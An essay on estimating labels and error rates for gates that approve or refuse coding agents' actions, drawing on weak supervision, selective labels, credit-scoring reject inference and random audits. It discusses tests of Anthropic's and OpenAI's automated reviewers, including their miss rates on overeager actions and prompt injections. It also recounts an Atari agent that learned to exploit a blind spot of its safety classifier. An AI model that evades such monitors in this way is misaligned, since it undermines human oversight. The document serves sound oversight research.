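*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the model fitting in step 2 with a short calculation on three voters at a time. For example, the voters could be a person, an automated reviewer and a conditional rule that refuses some pushes and approves others, all voting on the same set of pushes.

Let *v*ᵢ be voter *i*'s vote, +1 for "refuse" and −1 for "approve", and let *Y* be the true answer, also +1 or −1. The product *v*ᵢ*Y* is +1 when the voter is right and −1 when the voter is wrong. Its average is

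*a*ᵢ = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect voter. Nobody observes *Y*, but it cancels when we multiply two votes, because *Y*² = 1:

*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ = (*v*ᵢ*Y*)(*v*ⱼ*Y*)

If the two voters err independently, the average of this product equals the product of the averages:

E[*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ] = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ

The left side is 2 × (agreement rate) − 1, which the developer can count. Three voters form three pairs and therefore give three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third gives

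*a*₁² = (*a*₁*a*₂)(*a*₁*a*₃) / (*a*₂*a*₃)

Suppose the person and the reviewer agree on 74% of pushes, the person and the rule on 70%, and the reviewer and the rule on 65%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30.

- Person: *a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8, so the accuracy is 90%.
- Reviewer: *a*₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so the accuracy is 80%.
- Rule: *a*₃ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the accuracy is 75%.

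In the first pair, the person and the reviewer agree 74% of the time, because both are right 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2).

These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. If the person refuses a push that the other two approve, and half of all pushes deserve refusal, the odds in favor of refusal are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.25/0.75) = 0.75, a probability of 43%. A majority vote would have recorded an approval, but the label of 0.43 trains the classifier to treat this as a close case.

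### The assumptions behind the calculation

- **The voters err independently.** The Dawid-Skene model assumes this too.
- **Each voter is equally accurate on both kinds of request.** A voter that is right about 90% of safe pushes must also be right about 90% of dangerous ones.
- **The voters are better than chance.** Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement rates, so the data can't distinguish three good voters from three that are usually wrong.
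- **Abstaining has nothing to do with the true answer.** Otherwise the requests on which two voters overlap aren't typical.
- **The sample is large enough.** With 500 pushes, the agreement rate of 65% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If it came out at 63%, the estimate for the person would rise from 90% to 93%.

The second assumption works poorly for labeling danger because, when most requests are safe, it hides how many dangerous actions a voter misses. A single error rate per reviewer has the same problem. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) extends the method to accuracies that differ by class, provided the developer already knows how common each class is.

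Deny rules also violate the fourth assumption, because they never vote "approve". Two deny rules always agree when both vote, so they look perfectly accurate. Counting a missing vote as approval doesn't solve this, because two narrow rules that each match a different 3% of requests would agree on 94% of requests without ever matching the same one. The calculation therefore needs voters that can vote either way, such as people, automated reviewers and conditional rules like the ones Yu compiled from written policies.

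Ratner, De Sa and colleagues prove that the trained classifier's error falls as fast with more unlabeled data as it normally would with more labeled data, but only if the votes also capture everything an item's features indicate about its label. A rule that votes the same way on forced and ordinary pushes does not meet this condition if forced pushes are more dangerous.

### Two rules copied from one policy

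If a second rule copied from the same company policy as the first replaces the automated reviewer, the two rules always agree with each other, and each is right 75% of the time. The person is still right 90% of the time and agrees with each rule on 70% of pushes. The products are 0.40, 0.40 and 1, so the person's estimated *a*₁ is √(0.40 × 0.40 / 1) = 0.4.

Partial overlap causes a milder version of the same error. Suppose the second voter is again the automated reviewer, but its instructions now include the policy behind the rule, so the two voters agree on 85% of pushes instead of 65%.

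| Second voter | Estimate for the person (truly 90%) | Estimate for the second voter | Estimate for the rule (truly 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer (truly 80%) | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Reviewer that shares the rule's policy (truly 80%) | 76% | 96% | 88% |
| Copy of the rule (truly 75%) | 70% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the best voter gets the lowest estimate and the two rules look infallible, as in the Dawid-Skene model. The three agreement rates don't reveal the problem, because three equations with three unknowns usually have an exact solution. Ratner and colleagues give a starker example in the Snorkel paper, with five identical functions that are right half the time and five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and the others at 50%.

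With more than three voters, a developer can compare the estimates from different groups of three. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median across groups, leaving out any whose members depend on each other according to a list the user supplies. Companies often know which rules came from the same policy, so they could write such a list. Snorkel can also search for dependent voters automatically, which took about 15 seconds for 100 voters and 10,000 items. *Data Programming* describes several kinds of dependency, including "fixing", in which one voter votes mainly where another is wrong. An exception that allows pushes to a developer's own branch would have this relationship to a general ban on pushes.

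### Why the gate's log lacks the overlap

A gate stops at the first refusal, so when a deny rule blocks a push, the log contains only that rule's vote. It doesn't show whether the person, the automated reviewer or a second matching rule would also have blocked the push.

In the invented log of 10,000 requests, rules decided 300 and people decided 9,500. No request has more than one vote, so there are no agreement rates to calculate. Ratner and colleagues report the average number of votes per item for five Snorkel projects, and it ranged from 1.2 to 2.3. Estimating the labeling functions' accuracies improved the labels by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points over a simple majority vote. They also show that when votes are sparse, the greatest possible gain shrinks with the square of the number of votes per item.

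### Replaying the rules

Replaying every deterministic rule over every stored request, including those that people decided, can supply the missing votes. This takes almost no effort, whereas asking people to decide requests again would take much more. Yu used the same technique with a compiled gate to find training examples.

The replay must include rules that weren't in force when the request was made. A request reached a person only if no active deny rule matched it, so replaying the same rules on the 9,500 human decisions would produce only abstentions. Rules from other teams and rules added later can match some of these requests. For the 300 requests that rules refused, the replay shows which other rules would also have matched.

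Here are four requests after a replay of two deny rules, one against pushes and one against reading password files:

| Request | Decision in the log | Push rule | Password rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, team with the push rule | Refused by rule | Refuse | Abstain | Missing |
| Push, team without it | Approved by person | Refuse | Abstain | Approve |
| Script that reads a password file and pushes it, team with the push rule | Refused by rule | Refuse | Refuse | Missing |
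| `npm test` | Approved by person | Abstain | Abstain | Approve |

The second row provides the overlap between a rule and a person. In the earlier example of 100 pushes, people decided 40. When the rule is replayed on those 40, people's decisions agree with its verdict 10% of the time, with a standard error of about five percentage points. Human verdicts on the other 60 are still missing.

### What replay can't restore

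A stored command is only part of the gate's input. A rule may also have checked which branch was active, whether a file existed or whom an account had paid before. The command `python3 setup.py` may look the same a month later even if the script has changed. Without detailed logging, the command itself may not be available to replay.

Replaying the current rules shows what the gate would do now, which is enough to produce weak labels. Explaining an old refusal requires the rules in force at the time, which is possible only if the company kept their text and not just a digest of the settings.

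Developers can rerun an automated reviewer if they still have the same model and the conversation it read. However, its answers may vary between runs, and a newer model is a separate source of labels.

Asking a person again can't recreate their original judgment. In an example from Chew and colleagues, someone who watched three hours of television last week might say two hours the first time they are asked and four the next. Similarly, a user asked again about an old deletion makes a second judgment, in a different state of mind and perhaps knowing how things turned out.

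Replay also treats each request separately. If a gate had refused an early command, the agent might have tried a different approach and never made many of the later requests in the log.

### Pairing rules with human examples

Estimating accuracy from agreement uses no trusted labels, but oversight logs contain some human decisions. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) uses human labels to learn where a rule applies too broadly. Each rule comes with at least one exemplar, an example that a person labeled and then generalized into the rule. Someone who refuses a push and then writes a deny rule for `git push` produces the same pairing of exemplar and rule.

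Awasthi and colleagues assume that the rule is right near its exemplar and becomes unreliable further away. They train two networks together. One is the classifier, which gives the probability *p*(*x*) that the rule's label is correct for *x*. The other gives the probability *c*(*x*) that the rule properly applies to *x*. For each unlabeled item that the rule matches, the loss includes

−log[1 − *c*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))]

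Suppose a deny rule matches an ordinary push, and the classifier estimates the probability that the push deserves refusal, *p*(*x*), at 10%. If *c*(*x*) is 0.95, the penalty is 1.93, and training must either raise *p*(*x*) or lower *c*(*x*) to reduce it. If *c*(*x*) is 0.10, the penalty is only 0.09, so the rule has almost no influence on this example. Human labels determine which change occurs. The exemplar pulls *c*(*x*) toward 1, while any matching item that a person labeled differently pulls it toward 0. In a gate, those differing labels would come from replaying the rule on requests that people had approved.

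The researchers tested the method on five datasets. In one, they labeled 68 questions by type and spent 90 minutes turning them into 68 rules, which covered 4,637 more questions. The rules' labels were right only 64% of the time. After the second network discarded the doubtful ones, 98% of the remaining labels were right, and the final classifier was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the 68 human labels alone. The gains on the other four datasets were 0.8 to 4.2 points, and a competing method did better on one of them.

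The exemplars contributed little. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that tied rules to their exemplars, the results on the four datasets they checked changed by less than one point, and one improved. Most of the benefit seems to have come from letting the model limit which inputs each rule applies to, which a single error rate per rule doesn't allow.

### Correcting cheap labels with a small human sample

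Sometimes a developer needs a reliable rate more than a label for each request, for example the share of all requests that people would refuse. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap labels with a small number of human ones to estimate such quantities. Let *f*(*x*) be the cheap label, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and let *y* be the human label. With *N* requests that have only cheap labels and *n* that have both, the estimate is

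θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ]

The first term is the refusal rate according to the cheap labels. The second measures how much they overstate it, using the requests that people also judged. Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[Var(*f* − *y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*]

Suppose a developer has 10,000 stored requests and picks 1,000 at random, including some that rules had refused. People review this sample and refuse 40. On the same sample, an automated reviewer refuses 45 requests, including 32 that people also refused. A set of replayed rules refuses 90, including 36 of the 40 that people refused. On the other 9,000 requests, the automated reviewer refuses 5.0% and the rules refuse 9.4%.

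| Cheap labels | Agreement with people | Estimated human refusal rate | Margin | Margin after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0% | ±1.2 points | – |
| Automated reviewer | 97.9% | 5.0% − 0.5% = 4.5% | ±1.0 | ±0.9 |
| Replayed rules | 94.2% | 9.4% − 5.0% = 4.4% | ±1.6 | ±1.0 |

The correction removes most of the rules' bias, but the resulting estimate is less precise than one that ignores the rules. The rules agree with people on 94% of requests, but their 54 unnecessary refusals outnumber the 40 refusals people made. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the weak labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms of the estimate and choosing the weight that gives the smallest margin of error. In this example, the best weights are about 0.63 for the reviewer and 0.36 for the rules.

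The weak labels still need to be reasonably good. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests a squared correlation with human labels of at least 0.4 and considers anything below 0.2 too poor to use. In the example, the reviewer reaches 0.55 and the rules reach 0.33. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested comparisons in which a model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. *PPI++* improved the estimates slightly, and first learning where the model tended to agree with people improved them considerably more.

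*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for using human labels to correct an automated labeler's errors. The human-labeled cases must come from the same population as the rest, and the labeler must not have been trained on them. A labeler trained on those cases would make unusually few mistakes on them, so the correction would be too small.

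The human decisions already in an oversight log fail the first condition because they cover only requests that earlier checks let through. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) corrects for an uneven sample by weighting each human label by the odds that a case of its kind has no label. If people judged one in five requests of some kind, each of those labels gets a weight of four. But if a rule stops every push on a team, people judge none of them, so there are no labels to weight. The developer has to take a new random sample that includes refused requests.

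The same correction works for training. Song and colleagues describe its general form: calculate the training loss with automatic labels, then subtract the average error measured on the human-labeled sample. A developer could fit a simple refusal classifier this way. The guarantees cover standard statistical models such as logistic regression, so the method would be a reasonable heuristic for a large neural network, but without the same proof.

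### Language models as weak voters

Automated reviewers can judge every stored request and answer either way, so they could fill the gaps that deny rules leave. The main difficulty is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judged which of two replies was better. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

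*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. Ten small open-weight judges (five models, each with two prompts) had a correlation of 0.21 and were therefore worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges. Choosing different companies made little difference, since three Gemini models were about as correlated with each other as leading models from different companies were.

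This would badly distort the three-voter calculation. If three models are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, each pair agrees on about 93.5% of cases. The formula then puts their accuracy at 96.6%, which implies an error rate of 3.4% when the true rate is 8%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models this dependence instead of assuming that errors are independent.

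Another approach is to choose voters that rely on different evidence. *SALUS* (2026) looks for errors in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries. Its labeling functions compare execution results, examine the query's structure, or check whether the query matches the question's intent. On 298 tasks with verified labels, votes from different categories had an average correlation of 0.08, and removing a category lowered the F1 score by up to 0.044. Low correlation can also mean that the voters are weak, so the loss from removing a category is better evidence that each one contributed. For a gate, the equivalents might be a rule applied to the command, a test of which files the command would change, and a model that reads the conversation.

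A sample labeled by humans is still needed to find out what kind of mistakes a model makes. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) used one small language model for two labeling tasks on social media posts. In the search for suicidal thoughts, the model missed 29 of 65 relevant posts and wrongly flagged only two. In the search for posts about the writer's mental health, it found nearly all the relevant posts, but only 28% of its flags were correct. An automated reviewer could likewise be too lenient about deletions and too strict about emails, and a single accuracy figure for both would be wrong for each.

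*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) examined how to use a limited number of human labels with many imperfect model judges. Measuring how informative each judge's vote is and keeping all the judges usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate ones. If the same holds for a gate, a developer shouldn't discard a crude rule just because people often disagree with it. If people agree with only 10% of a rule's refusals but refuse just 3% of requests overall, the rule is still informative.

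## What can be learned about actions that no person reviewed?

In the invented log of 10,000 requests, written rules refused 300 before any person saw them. Running more rules on these requests adds rule verdicts but no human labels. Researchers call human labels in such data selective, because an earlier decision determines which cases get one. The requests that the rules refused have no human labels, so a developer has to extrapolate from requests that people reviewed or ask people to judge some of the refused ones.

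### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained on released defendants therefore estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), not P(*Y* | *X*), where *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the recorded facts and *D* = 1 means release. The two are equal if judges rely only on recorded facts, but even then there is no outcome data for defendants whose recorded facts always lead to jail.

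Some defendants have no chance of a label because they cannot be released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, whatever the judge thinks of the risk. Similarly, a deny rule blocks every command in a class, so none of those commands can get a label.

When a rule in an agent's gate blocks a push, nobody learns whether a person would have approved it or what it would have done. The human verdict is much easier to recover, because a person can judge a stored request without running it. The effect of the push was never observed, much as a court can't observe whether a defendant it jailed before trial would have returned.

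### Why dropping the rule refusals isn't enough

Training only on human decisions removes the rule-based refusals from the data, but it doesn't show what people would have decided about those actions. In the earlier example of 100 pushes, a rule refused 60 and people refused four of the other 40. If people had reviewed all 100, their refusal rate could have been anywhere from 4%, if they approved all 60, to 64%, if they refused all 60. The pooled label gives the 64% figure. Dropping the rule refusals gives 10%, which is correct only if people on both kinds of team would refuse pushes at the same rate.

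A new classifier can be compared with the rule without settling all 60 cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender testing an AI system on old decisions by loan officers. The lender has repayment data for loans that an officer approved and the AI would have refused, but not for loans that an officer refused and the AI would have approved. The cases without data determine how uncertain the comparison is. Similarly, if a classifier would refuse 45 of the 60 pushes and approve 15, only those 15 make it uncertain whether the classifier does better than the rule.

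Testing a model on labeled cases doesn't show how well it performs on unlabeled ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The county's data shows whether a child later had to leave home, but only for the calls that staff investigated. In a partly simulated version of the data, staff correctly screened out many calls, and a model trained on the investigated cases performed poorly on the rest. The researchers could see this failure only when they added the screened-out cases to the test. In the real data, the model's extrapolations largely agreed with the staff's confident decisions, so extrapolation can work.

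The researchers' remedy would backfire in a gate. When staff almost never investigate a certain kind of call, the researchers treat that consistent decision as the correct label. They justify this by the staff's expertise, but a rule produces consistent decisions without any expertise. Applied to pushes, the method would label every rule-based refusal as a true refusal and so restore the pooled label.

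Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that a case with no label under one decision-maker might have had one under another. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction. They start with the cases that the most lenient judges released, have the algorithm reject the riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the results. Teams without a push rule could serve as the lenient judges. However, these methods work best when cases reach decision-makers more or less at random, and teams choose their own rules.

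### How lenders treat rejected applicants

Lenders have faced this problem for decades. They know whether accepted applicants repaid but not whether rejected ones would have. Reject inference means estimating the missing outcomes and adding them to the training data. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation says in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for bank examiners, that a typical sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

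Few studies can check these estimates, but Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had data from a lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these, 66% went bad (at least three months of missed payments), compared with 39% of the loans the lender had accepted normally. The researchers trained models in different ways and tested them on the random loans:

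| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Label all of them bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Leave them out and reweight the accepted | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label them in proportion to assumed risk | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Label only selected, confident cases | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every rejected applicant as bad, the lending equivalent of a pooled label, gave the worst result of the ten methods tested. The best method left out rejected applicants who were very unlike the accepted ones, because a model's guesses about them are least reliable, and those so similar that they would add little. It did only modestly better than leaving out all rejected applicants.

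The choice of test data mattered more. When the researchers tested models only on accepted applicants, their estimates of AUC were off by about 0.12. Adding rejected applicants, with labels drawn at random based on earlier risk scores, reduced the error to about 0.01. A developer who tests a refusal classifier only on requests that reached people could misjudge its performance in a similar way.

*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the benefits of reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid, questionable. When lenders rejected people for unrecorded reasons, the estimates depend entirely on expert judgment, and nobody can test them. An alternative is to use outcomes from elsewhere, as *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does by checking rejected applicants' credit reports for defaults on other loans. Similarly, a developer might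 look at how people on another team judged the same command.

Lenders also decline some applicants by policy, regardless of their scores. For example, Kozodoi and colleagues note that staff may manually reject a person with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, even when the model predicts repayment. The FDIC calls such exceptions overrides. It expects banks to track them because they bring in information that the score doesn't use, and because a high volume makes the scoring system hard to evaluate. Lenders decline other applications for administrative reasons, such as missing documents. These applications resemble malformed requests, and *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, a modeler's blog post, warns against ignoring them.

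If the model's data doesn't include the court judgment, it can't explain why these applicants are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only if recorded facts explain which labels are missing and every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. When the logs are complete, a deny rule meets the first condition because its text explains every refusal, but it fails the second because no matching command reaches a person.

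### How Anthropic and OpenAI tested their reviewers

The tests of the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex also depended on which actions people had noticed or approved.

| Test sample | Result | What the sample leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed | Dangers that nobody noticed |
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 0.4% wrongly blocked | Enough dangerous calls to measure misses |
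| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed | Other kinds of danger |
| OpenAI: requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved | Requests that users had refused |
| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied | Dangers that the designers didn't think of |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% denied | Attacks that delete or tamper with data |

Anthropic took the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. These are real mistakes by agents, so they are more realistic than invented cases. The measured miss rate was 17%, but the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes actions that nobody noticed. Testers in Anthropic's later study missed most of the planted dangers, so many real ones may have gone unnoticed. If those are also harder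 for a model to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

The 0.4% is about 40 blocked calls in employees' everyday work. Anthropic counts these as errors but doesn't describe checking that every call was harmless. If a few were harmful, the reviewer was right to block them.

OpenAI's 99.1% comes from a sample of its employees' Codex sessions in March 2026. It measures how often the reviewer approves actions that users approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Some of the users' approvals were probably careless, so some of the denials in the remaining 0.9% may have been justified. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on other data because, they say, real traffic contains too few dangerous cases. They used the synthetic cases in the table and a benchmark called MonitoringBench, where the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs. A run counted as caught if the reviewer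 would have denied any of its actions, so the denied action may not have been the harmful one.

Synthetic cases solve the shortage of examples, but the share that a reviewer denies depends on which cases the designers included. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt injections, the share denied fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because the actions weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

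OpenAI also monitors how often users override the reviewer. These overrides provide human labels on the model's refusals, but users choose which refusals to contest. Someone whose agent has already found another way to do the task has little reason to override a denial, so a low override rate wouldn't prove that most denials were right.

Neither company describes a test on requests that written rules had refused. The published results therefore can't show whether either reviewer could safely replace a deny rule.

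### "Trial without Error": a classifier that replaced the human

An early experiment avoided selective labels at first by having a person check every action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play three Atari video games while a researcher watched every frame for about the first 4.5 hours. Whenever an agent was about to do something the team had defined as catastrophic, the researcher blocked the action, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set its threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe, which meant it also blocked some actions unnecessarily.

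The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen. It also worked on agents with different designs, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The Blocker also prevented every catastrophe in Space Invaders, where the agent wasn't allowed to shoot its own barriers.

Road Runner was harder because getting past the Blocker could raise the agent's score. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early Blocker kept deaths low for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker apparently didn't classify as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

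The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labeled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but the Blocker still didn't stop every death. The failure shows that good human labels can become inadequate when an agent learns to do something new.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed as

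*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

where *t* is the time per decision, *N* the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ the number of actions a person must watch to see one. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Coding agents that seldom attempt anything dangerous would present the same difficulty.

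More recent work in robotics automates more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate agent to decide when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over if that agent fails.

### When a model's refusals become training labels

Saunders and colleagues trained the Blocker on human decisions, but a company that retrains its classifier on a live log may include the classifier's own refusals. If the company labels them "refused", each mistaken refusal trains the classifier to repeat the mistake, as in the earlier push example.

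Leaving out the model's refusals prevents this, but mistakes can still persist. For example, a classifier might block a kind of request once people have refused more than half of the examples, and pass everything else to a person. If people would refuse 30% of a certain kind in the long run, there is still about a 5% chance that they refuse six or more of the first ten. In that case, the classifier blocks all further requests of that kind, so no person sees another one and the estimate never improves. An estimate that starts too low does improve, because people continue to see those requests. The classifier therefore becomes too strict over time.

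*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) shows with a proof how large the error can become when a model is retrained only on cases the current model accepted, instead of on every case. In its example, a lender has two groups of applicants who would all repay, but it accepts only the smaller group, 10% of the total. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the accepted group while lowering it for the other. Retraining on accepted applicants pushes this number to its maximum, so the model becomes almost certain that the other 90% would default. With labels for all applicants, it would predict a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. The example is deliberately extreme, and a more flexible model could fit both groups, but it would still have no data on the rejected one.

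Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a less extreme loop, in which a lender retrained its model on accepted applicants for 500 rounds. The model improved as data accumulated, but it never matched one that had every label. On average, the share of accepted loans that went bad was about six percentage points higher than with the fully labeled model. This evidence comes from simulated lending, so applying it to coding agents is an inference.

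A related feedback loop could affect Anthropic's test data. Anthropic plans to keep expanding its set of real overeager actions, and some of the original 52 came from employees' denials. As employees switch to auto mode, they see fewer prompts and produce fewer denials, so more of the new cases will have to come from actions flagged later.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case. For each unlabeled case, the developer states a range for the probability of a positive label, and training minimizes an upper bound on the loss over that range. They prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from one trained on complete labels. For a simple linear model, the limit after one round of retraining is proportional to the share of unlabeled cases times the average width of their ranges. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every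 label. It works best when the ranges are narrow, and a developer can narrow them by asking people.

### Random audits

In an audit, the developer picks some refused requests at random and shows them to reviewers without running them. Suppose reviewers judge 30 of the 300 requests that rules refused and find that 12 were legitimate. The estimate for the whole group is *p* = 12/30, or 40%. With *n* = 30 and *N* = 300, its standard error is

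√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)] ≈ 0.085

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from roughly 23% to 57%. Between about 70 and 170 of the 300 refusals therefore stopped something a reviewer would have allowed. This range is wide, but it rules out that nearly all the refusals were right or that nearly all were wrong. About 71 reviews would narrow the margin to ten percentage points.

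Auditing an agent's log takes only reviewers' time, although it yields their opinions and not the actions' effects. The equivalent in lending is far more expensive. *Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring* reports the view that the only robust form of reject inference is to accept some rejected applicants and see what happens. The FDIC explains that banks use estimates instead because making such loans just to improve a model would be too expensive and could do harm. About 1,300 of the 1,967 random loans in Spain went bad.

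To combine the audit with the rest of the log, the developer can use inverse-probability weights. If request *i* had a probability πᵢ of reaching a reviewer, its label counts 1/πᵢ times:

estimated refusal rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a human refusal and 0 for an approval, the sum covers the requests that people judged, and *N* is now the 9,800 requests that passed the format check. The 9,500 requests that went to people had a probability of 1. The audited ones had a probability of 0.1, so each stands for ten requests. Reviewers would have refused 18 of them, which gives

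(285 + 18 × 10) / 9,800 = 4.7%

with an interval of 4.2% to 5.3%. Using only the original human decisions would have given 3.0%, and counting every rule refusal as a human one would have given 6.0%. The same weights work in training, where each audited request counts ten times in the loss.

Without the audit, πᵢ is zero for the 300 requests, so their weight, 1/πᵢ, is undefined. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls the missing condition positivity, which requires every kind of case to have a non-negligible chance of getting a label. Very small chances are also a problem. If reviewers saw only three of the 300 requests, each answer would have a weight of 100 and could move the estimate for the whole log by one percentage point.

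Positivity also has to hold for each rule the developer wants to evaluate. If one rule accounts for five of the 300 refusals, a random sample of 30 has a 59% chance of including none of them. The developer can instead sample a few requests from every rule and weight them accordingly. Regularly auditing a share of the classifier's own refusals would also break the loop described earlier. If reviewers saw 10% of the next 1,000 requests of the kind it wrongly blocks, their 100 decisions would give an estimated refusal rate near 30%, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

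The estimate depends on how accurate the reviews are. If auditors approve requests as readily as the testers in Anthropic's study did, some of the 12 "legitimate" requests will be dangerous ones they missed. Reviews should be more accurate if auditors see the original context, aren't told that a rule refused the request, and ask the user whose agent made it.

Random audits are less useful for actions that a rule or a model approved without human review. If 0.5% of these actions are dangerous, a random sample of 30 has an 86% chance of containing none. Even if auditors reviewed 300 and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%. Planting dangerous commands is a much more efficient way to measure how often a reviewer misses them, but it can't show how often such commands occur in real work.

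## How should a reward model or classifier use the source of a refusal?

A developer who knows the source of each refusal can use it to select or weight training examples, or give it to the model as an input or a prediction target. The developer can also keep written rules outside the model as ordinary code and train only on human decisions. This last design looks best for most gates, because a rule then applies exactly as written and stops applying when someone repeals it. The evidence is indirect, since most of the relevant experiments concern chatbots that learn to decline harmful requests.

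### Selecting and weighting the labels

The simplest design trains a classifier only on human decisions, with the usual cross-entropy loss. In the example of 100 pushes, where a rule refused 60 and people refused four of the other 40, a push gets a score of 10%. This design needs a trustworthy source field and random audits that supply human labels for actions the rules always stop. Disagreement between people also limits its accuracy, because no classifier can match all the reviewers when they disagree. Turan measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 among reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions by hand, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

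Keeping the rule refusals at a reduced weight looks like a compromise. The developer multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its source:

loss = Σᵢ *w*(*s*ᵢ) × cross-entropy(*y*ᵢ, *p*(*x*ᵢ))

If human decisions have a weight of 1 and rule refusals a weight of *w*, the classifier's best estimate for a push is (60*w* + 4) / (60*w* + 40). That is 64% at *w* = 1, 49% at 0.5 and 22% at 0.1. Only a weight of zero gives the 10% rate at which people refused. The effect of a given weight also depends on how often agents ask to push. If agents on the teams with the rule asked ten times as often, the estimate would be 64% even at a weight of 0.1.

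Weights are better suited to correcting for repetition. If one click on "don't ask again" led to 51 approvals of `npm test`, weighting each approval by 1/51 makes the click count once.

### The source as an input

A classifier can also take the source *s* as an input and learn *p*(*x*, *s*). The developer then sets *s* to "person" when using the classifier, which again predicts about 10% for a push. The developer hopes that the rule refusals still help the classifier learn something about commands in general.

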